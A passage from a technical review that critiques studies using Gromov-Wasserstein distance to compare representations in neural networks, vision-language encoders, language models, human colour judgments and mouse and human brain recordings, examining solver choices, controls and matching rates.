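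The score also depends on a cloud's size, so a cloud with exactly the baseline's shape but one and a half times its size would score 0.5. Clouds grow when the units form well-separated groups, because the leading eigenvalues, which scale the diffusion coordinates, then approach 1. Suppose the five final coordinates have eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in a baseline network and close to 1 in a clustered one. If the coordinates are equally spread out before scaling, the clustered cloud is about 1.4 times as large, so its score can't exceed 0.6 whatever its shape. Bertram and colleagues do not mention rescaling the clouds, so the size of this effect is unknown.

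### Which solver produced the numbers

Bertram and colleagues state that they used entropic regularisation, but the function they name, `gromov_wasserstein2` from the package Python Optimal Transport (POT), has no entropy term in its objective. Vautier, Courty and colleagues describe it as a conditional-gradient solver in *Source code for ot.gromov._gw*. POT's entropic version is a separate function in which the user sets a penalty $\varepsilon$, and Bertram and colleagues report no $\varepsilon$. If they named the right function, the published values are unregularised, so blurring of the coupling did not lower them.

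The same function returns the minimum without taking its square root, which the paper's formula includes. If the analysis code also omitted the root, similarities of 0.958 and 0.502 would become about 0.80 and 0.29 under the published formula. The clustered networks would still be much further from the baseline, but the baseline networks would look less alike than they do in the table.

Solver error is harder to rule out. Vautier and colleagues document the evenly spread coupling as the default starting point, and the paper does not mention any others. A poor local minimum would lower the similarity, but by at most 0.042 between baseline networks, the gap between 0.958 and 1. No such limit applies to the clustered networks, whose scores also vary much more (a standard error of 0.022 compared with 0.001). The lower bound from sorted distances would provide a limit and takes little compute.

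### The cloud or the distance

The experiment compares GW on units with RSA, CKA and Procrustes on images, so it changes both the point cloud and the measure. In the imaginary networks, GW applied to images misses the reorganisation, as the other measures do. Images a and b are exactly 2 apart in both networks, so the GW distance between the image clouds is zero, and CKA and Procrustes $R^2$ are both 1. The GW distance between the unit clouds is 0.77.

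The published comparison omits a simple control, which is to compute GW between the clouds of 500 images as well. If that similarity stayed at the level found between baseline networks, the choice of cloud would explain most of the contrast in the results. GW has an advantage here because the other measures can't compare unmatched units. But simpler statistics of the units also separate the two groups. The clustered units had significantly lower mean tuning and higher variance, because each responded strongly to one digit and weakly to the rest.

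Bertram and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that earlier work had already shown that RSA, CKA and Procrustes reflect what a linear readout can decode, and that these measures were never meant to show that two networks share a circuit. They claim two contributions, the controlled manipulation of the units and a measure of how units are organised, which the other methods leave out. The manipulation shows that networks can arrange images alike while organising their units differently, but it doesn't show that GW is a better measure than the others on the same point cloud.

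### Do the networks use different circuits?

The researchers go further and argue that the two groups of networks solve the task with different internal architectures, citing several measurements besides GW.

| Measurement | Baseline | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution entropy, 800 units | 5.92 | 5.76 |
| Attribution overlap between digits, 800 units | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Assortativity, 800 units | 0.077 | 0.086 |
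| Assortativity, 32 channels | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Attribution estimates how much each unit contributes to a digit's score by multiplying the unit's activity by the score's sensitivity to that activity. Attribution entropy is high when many units contribute. An entropy of 5.92 corresponds to an even spread over about 372 units, and 5.76 to about 316. Overlap is the similarity between attribution patterns for different digits. Assortativity measures whether units with similar weights tend to prefer the same digit.

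All five differences are significant, but most are modest. The clustered networks concentrate each digit on about 15% fewer units, a much smaller change than the halving of GW similarity. The largest difference is in the assortativity of the 32 channels in the second convolutional layer. The blur result is the weakest. It averages three levels of blur, none of which shows a significant difference on its own. The clustered networks are slightly but significantly less accurate on clean images (98.3% against 98.6%), so the two groups are not perfectly matched on the task either.

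Most of these differences follow fairly directly from the loss. It rewards units for specialising in a digit, and specialised units contribute to fewer digits. The researchers acknowledge that the loss changes tuning sharpness, connectivity and the shape of the manifold. Separating these effects would require networks with equally sharp tuning but no clustering, which they suggest producing with dropout or a penalty on large weights. They describe the experiment as an existence proof in a shallow network and leave deeper networks and other training objectives as open questions.

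More generally, GW is limited in what it can reveal about circuits because the encoding manifold contains only the units' responses. If two networks' units produce identical responses through different connections, the GW distance between their manifolds is zero. A large distance shows that the responses are organised differently, but researchers still have to trace the connections to find out why.

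### An early spectral relative

Most other work on trained networks uses inputs as points. *The Shape of Data* (2019) introduced a way to compare such clouds without searching for a coupling. It links each point to its five nearest neighbours and imagines heat spreading along the links. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes this flow, the heat trace

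$$h(t) = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

measures how much heat remains where it started after time $t$. Short times reflect local structure. At very long times, $h(t)$ approaches the number of separate pieces in the graph. The distance between two clouds is the largest difference between their heat traces over a range of times, multiplied by $e^{-2(t + 1/t)}$, which gives most weight to times around 1.

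In the underlying theory, this is a lower bound on Mémoli's spectral version of GW, which compares heat flow between pairs of points instead of distances. Clouds with different shapes can share the same eigenvalues, so a value of zero doesn't prove that two clouds have the same shape. But the running time is nearly linear in the number of points.

The distances between layers of the image classifier VGG-16 varied little across ten copies trained from different initialisations. During training, VGG-16's last layer moved closer to its own final state and to the final state of ResNet-20's last layer, although ResNet-20 has about one-fiftieth as many parameters and its last layer has 64 dimensions instead of 512. In a comparison of word embeddings in 16 languages that used no dictionary, related languages were closer together.

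*The Shape of Data* examines sample size more closely than the other studies of trained networks discussed here. It notes that an unbiased estimator cannot be expected, plots the distance against the number of images for two image datasets, and reports that the distance does not diverge too much as the sample grows. Later studies have used the method as a baseline for full GW, with mixed results, and faster solvers have weakened the main reason for preferring it.

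### Finding layers that do the same job

*Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) uses GW to divide a network into groups of layers. The method passes the same inputs through every layer, treats each input as a point, and computes the GW distance between each pair of layers. Large distances mark where the representation changes, and these places become the boundaries between groups.

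They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A transformer with three blocks received two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computed

$$c_1 = (a + b) \bmod 59, \qquad c_2 = (c_1 + b) \bmod 31, \qquad c = (c_2 + b) \bmod 17.$$

They trained one block at a time, so that the first block's output encoded $c_1$ and the second's encoded $c_2$. They then compared 93 representations inside the network with $c_1$, $c_2$ and the final answer $c$, using 1,000 of the roughly 3,500 possible inputs. The closest representation to $c_1$ was the first block's output, at a GW distance of 0.02, and the closest to $c_2$ was the second block's output, at 0.03. For $c$, nine representations tied at about 0.04, including the outputs of the second and third blocks.

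This is encouraging for the two intermediate results. A linear probe, which uses linear regression to predict a result from a layer, fitted $c_1$ perfectly from 22 representations, so it could not single out the right one. But a probe is meant to find every layer where the information is available, whereas GW finds the layer whose overall geometry is most like the target's.

Gao and colleagues then studied BERT, a language model with 12 blocks, after training it to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Blocks 1 to 8 formed one group and blocks 9 to 12 another. The division persisted in sparser versions of the model and across three random seeds. Before this training, BERT classified reviews at chance level and its blocks barely differed.

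To check that the boundary matters, they froze the early blocks and trained only the later ones:

| Blocks trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 97.87% |
| 8 to 12 | 97.47% |
| 9 to 12 | 97.43% |
| 10 to 12 | 97.19% |
| 11 and 12 | 96.70% |
| 12 only | 93.11% |

Freezing block 8 lowers performance by only 0.04 points and freezing block 9 lowers it by 0.24, which fits the boundary. However, the drop keeps growing for later blocks and is by far the largest for block 11. Earlier work had already found that fine-tuning mostly changes late layers, and that finding alone would predict much the same pattern.

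A test of model compression is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only the first few blocks of BERT, choosing the number from the size of the last group. On the movie-review dataset SST2, two blocks reached 91.86%, and four and eight blocks both reached 90.25%. A larger model should not be worse, so differences of this size may be noise. It is also unclear why a change in the last blocks should determine how many of the first blocks to keep.

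Every layer in all these experiments processes the same inputs, so the inputs are paired, but GW ignores the pairing. The couplings that Gao and colleagues plot for batches of 16 reviews rearrange the reviews, matching those in one layer to different ones in another. They present this flexibility as an advantage, but it also means that two layers can have a small GW distance even if they put different reviews in the same places. Calling such layers "functionally similar" is therefore questionable. Because the pairs are known, researchers could compare the two distance tables directly. Gao and colleagues included such a measure as a baseline, and it showed no clear groups on the Yelp data. CKA, which also uses the pairs, showed groups similar to those from GW, with more variation inside them.

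The coupling may not be needed to find the boundary. Histograms of the distances between reviews also change sharply at block 9, so the simple bound from sorted distances might reveal the same groups. If the scale of the activity changes from block to block, it would contribute to both results. For ResNet9, an image classifier, the researchers judged GW to be the most consistent with how the image of a ship changes from layer to layer. They made this comparison by eye and had no independent division of the network to check it against. The heat-trace distance showed no clear pattern for ResNet9.

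For the arithmetic task, the researchers used a sample of 1,000 inputs to reduce the time per comparison from two minutes to five seconds, but they did not report whether this changed the distances. Because the layers share their inputs, the distance between layers that arrange them identically is zero at any sample size, but the distance between layers that arrange them differently can still depend on the number of inputs.

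### Choosing a vision encoder for a language model

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, with a language model. A small network called a projector translates between them. In *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether GW could identify the best encoder in about a minute, before the combined model was trained. Training one combination took about 68 GPU-hours.

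One experiment used 1,000 images with captions. A vision encoder's representations of the images formed one point cloud, and a language model's representations of the captions formed the other. Distances were measured as angles, and one cloud was rescaled so that both had the same median distance, which removes the most obvious effect of scale. Each caption belongs to a known image, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance does not use this information.

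To test the predictions, they trained more than 60 complete models from 18 encoders and scored them on nine benchmarks. The table shows the absolute correlation between each selection rule and the final score for 14 of the encoders.

| Selection rule | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GW distance | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy of the encoder alone | 0.46 | 0.39 |
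| Canonical correlation | 0.04 | 0.01 |

GW has the highest correlations, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours has the wrong sign, with more similar encoders doing worse. The 95% confidence interval for GW's Pearson correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.88, and RSA's from about −0.07 to 0.80, so 14 encoders are too few to establish that GW predicts better than RSA. Li and colleagues left out four encoders because no comparable accuracy score existed for them. Three of these learned without any text, and knowing how well GW predicts their results would be especially useful.

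The selection results are more impressive. The researchers divided the encoders into eight large and ten small ones and selected the encoder with the lowest GW distance in each group. They did this for two language models and, for one of them, with a second training dataset. Selecting by GW distance found the best encoder in all six comparisons, while selecting by the encoder's own accuracy did so in three. Among the large encoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the one with the lowest GW distance averaged 66.4 across the benchmarks, compared with 64.6 for the most accurate encoder and 60.2 for the worst.

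These six successes are not independent, because the encoders ranked similarly with both language models. But even if they count as only two independent tests, one per size group, the probability of picking the best encoder both times by luck is 1 in 80. So GW probably helps predict which encoder will work well.

The explanation is less certain. Li and colleagues argue that a small GW distance makes the two representations compatible, so that the projector has a simpler function to learn. They support this with a bound on how sharply the best possible projector $g^*$ has to stretch distances:

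$$L_{g^*} \leq 1 + \frac{2\rho + \mathrm{GW}_\infty}{r}.$$

Here $\mathrm{GW}_\infty$ is the worst mismatch under the best coupling, $\rho$ is the projector's largest error on the pairs that this coupling matches, and $r$ is the smallest distance between two different images. The experiments measure the average mismatch, which can be small even if the worst one is large. The error $\rho$ can also be large if the coupling matches images with the wrong captions, and the researchers do not report how often it matches them correctly. The distance $r$ shrinks as the sample includes more similar images, and it is zero for a continuous population of images, which makes the bound uninformative.

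The ranking of encoders is also stable across both language models, so an encoder's performance may have little to do with its compatibility with a particular language model. The two language models might have similar geometry, in which case general encoder quality and compatibility could both explain the ranking. Testing this would require a language model whose geometry favours a different encoder.

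Here too, the solver does not seem to match the definition. The paper defines GW with the absolute difference between distances and cites POT's conditional-gradient method, but the function that Vautier and colleagues document offers only a squared difference or a Kullback–Leibler loss. The researchers may have found a coupling that minimises one penalty and then scored it with another, which would make the reported values too large by an unknown amount. This would not necessarily affect the ranking, but it would make the values harder to compare with other work.

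Li and colleagues varied the number of image-caption pairs to measure running time, but did not report how the distances or the ranking of encoders changed. They had over half a million pairs, enough to repeat the selection on several separate samples of 1,000. This would take minutes per encoder and show whether the same encoder is selected each time.

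## Matching people, brains and models without labelled pairs

Most of the studies so far used the coupling only to compute a distance. In unsupervised alignment, the main result is the coupling itself, which matches items in one system to items in the other. Masafumi Oizumi's group at the University of Tokyo has applied this approach to colour judgments and brain recordings. The two systems being compared usually respond to the same items, so the researchers know the correct pairs. They withhold these pairs from the solver and use them afterwards to score its matches.

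### Scoring a coupling

The group's guide to the method, *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* (2025), comes with a software toolbox called GWTune. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each system, make a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of items, and give every item equal weight.
2. Run an entropic GW solver many times with different values of the penalty $\varepsilon$.
3. Keep the coupling with the lowest GW value, computed without the penalty.
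4. Count an item as correct if the coupling sends more of its weight to the same item in the other system than to any other item. The share of correct items is the matching rate.

The labels are not used until step 4. Picking the run with the highest matching rate instead would credit the solver with answers it could not have identified without them.

A random one-to-one matching of $n$ items gets one item right on average, so chance accuracy is $1/n$, or 1.1% for 93 colours and 0.2% for 515 images.

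### Colours in people and language models

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked whether one person's red occupies the same place among the colours as another's. They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so the researchers had to pool ratings across people. They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision, estimated a table of distances for each group, and ran the solver 200 times. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

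On average, 51% of colours matched themselves. The correct colour was among the three strongest matches for 83% of colours and among the five strongest for 94%, compared with 3.2% and 5.4% by chance, so most errors were near misses. Colour-blind people's judgments could not be aligned with those of people with typical vision.

Kawakita and colleagues treat a correct match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience. They also conjecture that people whose structures do not match must have different experiences. That conclusion would require ruling out noise in the ratings, which can also prevent a match.

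*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) compares the same human ratings with those of two OpenAI language models from 2023. The models received each colour as a text code and rated every pair on the same scale from 0 to 7. The researchers also computed distances between the colours in two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB, and tried 500 values of $\varepsilon$ for each comparison.

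| Compared with people with typical vision | Rank correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The matching rate depends on how precise the tables are as well as on how similar the two systems are. GPT-4's rate of 91.4%, compared with 51% between two groups of people, therefore does not show that GPT-4 is more similar to people than people are to each other. The comparison with GPT-4 averaged the ratings of all 426 people, with up to 16 ratings per pair of colours, while each group of 128 people supplied fewer than five per pair.

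The colour-blind group's low score is less likely to be due to a shortage of ratings, since that group was twice as large as the groups of 128. Its ratings could still be noisier if its members differed more from each other.

Kawakita and colleagues describe the results for the two colour systems as almost at chance. Four colours were matched correctly for LAB and five for RGB. A random one-to-one matching gets at least four right about 2% of the time and at least five about 0.4% of the time, so the systems may share a little structure with human judgment that the solver can use.

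### What a high correlation can hide

LAB's correlation with people is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but its matching rate is about a twentieth of GPT-4's. This can happen because a correlation may come mostly from broad categories.

Suppose two people rate how different 60 animals and 40 tools are from one another. Both rate any animal and any tool as very different, and any two items of the same kind as fairly similar. The small differences within each kind are random and unrelated between the two people. The rank correlation between their tables is about 0.75, close to GPT-4's score. The best coupling matches animals with animals and tools with tools, but within each kind the matches depend only on the random differences. On average, one animal and one tool are matched correctly, a matching rate of 2%.

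Only a perfect rank correlation is guaranteed to rule this out. If both tables rank all distances in the same order, without ties, the correct matching pairs the two sorted lists of distances in order. It therefore reaches the lower bound from sorted distances described earlier, and no other coupling does.

The result also explains a possible weakness in the LAB comparison. People and GPT-4 used a rating scale that stops at 7, while LAB distances came from a formula without that ceiling. This difference in scale affects GW but not rank correlation. Since the ranks agreed only partly, the different scales could have changed which coupling was best. Replacing the distances in both tables with their ranks and rerunning the solver would test this.

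Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) found a case similar to the example of animals and tools in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*. They generated 72 images of objects, 12 each of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of each pair. Sixteen people arranged the images on a screen by how similar the materials were, then described each image in words. A language model converted the descriptions into vectors, which gave a second table of distances.

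| Comparison | Rank correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements and descriptions, group averages | 0.74 | 12.5% |
| Arrangements and descriptions, single people | 0.09 to 0.53 | 1.4% to 6.9% |
| Average arrangement and the image model OpenCLIP | 0.68 | 15.3% |

Chance is 1.4%, or one image matched correctly. A solver that always found the right type of material and then guessed among its 12 images would get six right on average, or 8.3%. The group result is nine correct matches, so knowing the type could account for most of it. OpenCLIP's advantage over the descriptions is only two images.

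Liao and colleagues conclude that words capture materials coarsely and miss visual detail. Mismatches were more common among the blended materials, which are hard to name. However, the language model that encoded the descriptions may also have lost detail, and a different encoder improved the alignment slightly.

### The same images in different brains

In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to brain recordings from 32 mice. They randomly divided the mice into two groups of 16 and pooled each group's neurons into a "pseudo-mouse" with 400 to 1,200 neurons per brain area. Each mouse had seen 118 natural scenes 50 times each. The researchers ran the solver 100 times per comparison and repeated the analysis with ten random divisions of the mice.

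| Mouse brain area | Average matching rate (chance 0.85%) |
|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | 93.6% |
| Rostrolateral visual area | 71.1% |
| Lateromedial visual area | 47.4% |
| Anterolateral visual area | 90.2% |
| Posteromedial visual area | 88.9% |
| Anteromedial visual area | 100.0% |
| Visual thalamus | 2.8% |
| Hippocampus (CA1) | 0.8% |

Different areas sometimes matched too. The anteromedial and anterolateral areas had a correlation of 0.77 and a matching rate of 89.4%. V1 and the lateromedial area had a correlation of 0.53 but a matching rate of only 2.2%. Within the lateromedial area, matching rates varied widely across the ten divisions even though correlations stayed around 0.7.

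The human data came from fMRI scans of eight people, whom Takeda and colleagues divided into groups of four. All eight had seen the same 515 images three times. The researchers also counted how often an image's strongest match belonged to the same category, such as birds or chairs. The chance rate is 18.7%, rather than the 1.25% expected from 80 categories of equal size, because some categories are very large.

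The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of wrongly matched images whose match was in the right category.

| Human brain area | Same image | Same category | Errors within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 21% | 37% | 20% |
| V3 | 7.2% | 29% | 23% |
| Posterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 41% | 34% |
| Anterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 42% | 35% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 6.2% | 34% | 30% |
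| Retrosplenial cortex | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance | 0.2% | 18.7% | 19% |

V1 identifies individual images best, but its wrong matches are in the right category barely more often than by chance. In ventral temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, about a third of the wrong matches are in the right category. A single correlation for each area would not separate image-level similarity from category-level similarity.

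These results concern groups, and Takeda and colleagues found that alignment between individuals was statistically unreliable in both datasets. The ten divisions also reuse the same animals or people, so agreement among them does not show how well the result would hold in new animals or people.

### When ignoring the pairs loses information

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct pairs. A paired comparison such as RSA can test whether the correct pairing fits better than random pairings. Unsupervised alignment is a much harder test, because the correct pairing has to fit better than every alternative, and the solver has to find it. Recovering the correct pairs is therefore strong evidence of shared structure, but alignment can fail even when structure is shared, so failure is only weak evidence against it.

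In the mouse thalamus, for example, the two pseudo-mice had a correlation of about 0.4, but the matching rate was close to chance. The relations between images are partly similar in the two groups, but not similar enough for the solver to match the images without labels. Takeda and colleagues go too far when they conclude that human retrosplenial cortex has no common structure at all, since they also report a moderate correlation there. That conclusion is more plausible for the medial temporal lobe.

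They do not present their method as superior to RSA. Withholding the pairs makes sense if the question is whether relations alone determine an item's identity, or if the true correspondence might differ from the labels. In one of their scenarios, every item in one brain corresponds to a different item in the other. This can happen when the items form a ring, because its symmetry allows many equally good matchings. RSA with fixed labels would not find such a shift. But if the question is only whether two systems treat the same items similarly, discarding reliable labels makes the test less sensitive for no benefit.

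### How the number of items affects the search

Ninety-three colours allow about $10^{144}$ one-to-one matchings, so nobody can check them all. More items make the search larger, but they also provide more information about each item. The effect of swapping two items, $i$ and $j$, shows why. Starting from the correct matching, the swap changes the average squared mismatch by

$$\frac{4}{n^2} \sum_{k \neq i,j} (D_{ik} - D_{jk})(D'_{ik} - D'_{jk}).$$

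Each other item $k$ contributes one term, which is positive if both systems agree on which of $i$ and $j$ is closer to $k$. If the sum is negative, the wrong matching fits better than the correct one. More items add more terms, which helps noise cancel. But if the new items are close to the old ones, such as extra shades of blue, the differences for neighbouring items are small and noise can easily reverse them.

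For example, suppose the distances within each table are independent Gaussian values and the correlation between the two tables is 0.4. With 20 items, about eight of the 190 possible swaps would improve the fit. With 118 items, the expected number is about 0.02 out of 6,903. A larger set can therefore be safer, at least against single swaps, even though it allows many more matchings.

Real images are not independent in this way. For the thalamus, the correlation was about 0.4 across 118 images, and the solver still failed. The thalamus's shared structure may be too coarse to distinguish individual images, or the solver may have missed the best coupling. Researchers who know the pairs can distinguish these cases by computing the GW value of the correct matching. If it is lower than the solver's value, the solver missed the best coupling. If it is higher, a wrong matching fits the tables better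 than the correct one, and more runs will not help.

In the colour study's 500 runs for people and GPT-4, lower GW values tended to go with higher matching rates, which is some reassurance about the search. Takeda and colleagues used only 100 runs for the much larger search over 515 images, so solver error is a greater concern there.

These results cannot isolate the effect of the number of images. The human data had more images than the mouse data and lower matching rates, but also fewer subjects per group, fewer presentations and a less direct measure of neural activity. Repeating the human analysis with random subsets of 118 images would hold everything else constant.

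The choice of items matters as well as their number. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched image representations to text representations without labelled pairs by searching for the one-to-one matching that best preserves pairwise relations. They succeeded for many sets of items but not all, and developed a way to select sets for which a good match is likely. A high rate of correct matches on a set chosen this way would be weak evidence of how often arbitrary items can be matched.

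### Brain signals and language-model layers

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used GW without examining the coupling. Parra compared fMRI responses from six people who had read 243 sentences with each layer of OPT-2.7b, with and without the model's information about word order. OPT-2.7b was the language model whose activity best predicted the brain data.

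With word order, the GW distance to the brain data fell steadily through the layers, and CKA rose to between 0.61 and 0.87 in the final layers. Without word order, the GW distance spiked in the middle layers and CKA was much lower. Parra takes the GW results as independent proof that the brain and the model have similar representations and share a topology.

The GW results do not establish either claim. Shapes with different topologies can have a small GW distance, as the thin torus and the ring do. The distance can also be small when the matches are wrong, and Parra does not report the fraction of correct matches, which would be 0.4% by chance. Noise could contribute too, because Parra divides each table of distances by its mean, and tables of high-dimensional noise are nearly uniform after this rescaling. If distances in the later layers are more uniform, that alone could make those layers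 look closer to noisy brain data. Shuffling each voxel's responses across sentences would provide a baseline.

CKA is better evidence here because it uses the known sentence pairs. In the study's regression, CKA's coefficient was significant but GW's was not (p = 0.10).

### Five rats and four odours

Sometimes there are no correct pairs to score a coupling against. *Unsupervised Neuronal Matching with Spontaneous Neuronal Activity* (2025) proposes matching neurons by their activity when there is no shared stimulus, using an extension of GW that compares several distance tables at once. In other experiments, the items have no exact counterparts but do share some labels.

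In *Optimal Transport for Latent Integration*, Yuan, Shahbaba and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of this kind from the hippocampus of five rats. The rats smelled odours in a fixed sequence and had to judge whether each one came in the right position. The analysis covered four odours, with 133 to 207 trials and 46 to 104 neurons per rat. No trial in one rat corresponds to a specific trial in another, though trials with the same odour should be related.

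After compressing the activity in each trial to a few numbers, Yuan and colleagues used a fused version of GW, which minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[(1-\alpha)\,M_{ik} + \alpha\,(D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\right] P_{ik}P_{jl}.$$

Here $M_{ik}$ is the difference between the odour labels of trial $i$ in one rat and trial $k$ in another. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary GW, and $\alpha = 0$ uses only the labels. The researchers treated 20% of each rat's trials as labelled and trained a classifier on them to predict the odours in the rest. They used these predictions to align the other rats' labelled trials with the unlabelled ones, then retrained the classifier on the combined data. Average accuracy was about 10% higher than with one rat's data alone.

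Even the shared labels correspond only partly. Odour A always came first, after a period of running, and the neural activity recorded for it differed clearly from that for the other three. The proportions of odours can also differ between rats, but a coupling has to match all the weight. If odour A makes up 30% of one rat's trials and 25% of another's, at least 5% of the weight has to match A in the first rat with a different odour in the second.

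The classifier may also explain part of the gain in accuracy. It assigned each trial the most common odour among its 25 nearest labelled trials, but only 20% of each rat's trials, about 27 to 41, were labelled. For the rat with 27, each prediction used almost all the labelled trials, so the classifier would usually choose the same odour. Pooling the five rats provides about 167 labelled trials, which makes 25 neighbours a much more reasonable number. Comparing the result with a single-rat classifier that uses fewer neighbours, and with an alignment at $\alpha = 0$, would show how much the geometry contributed.
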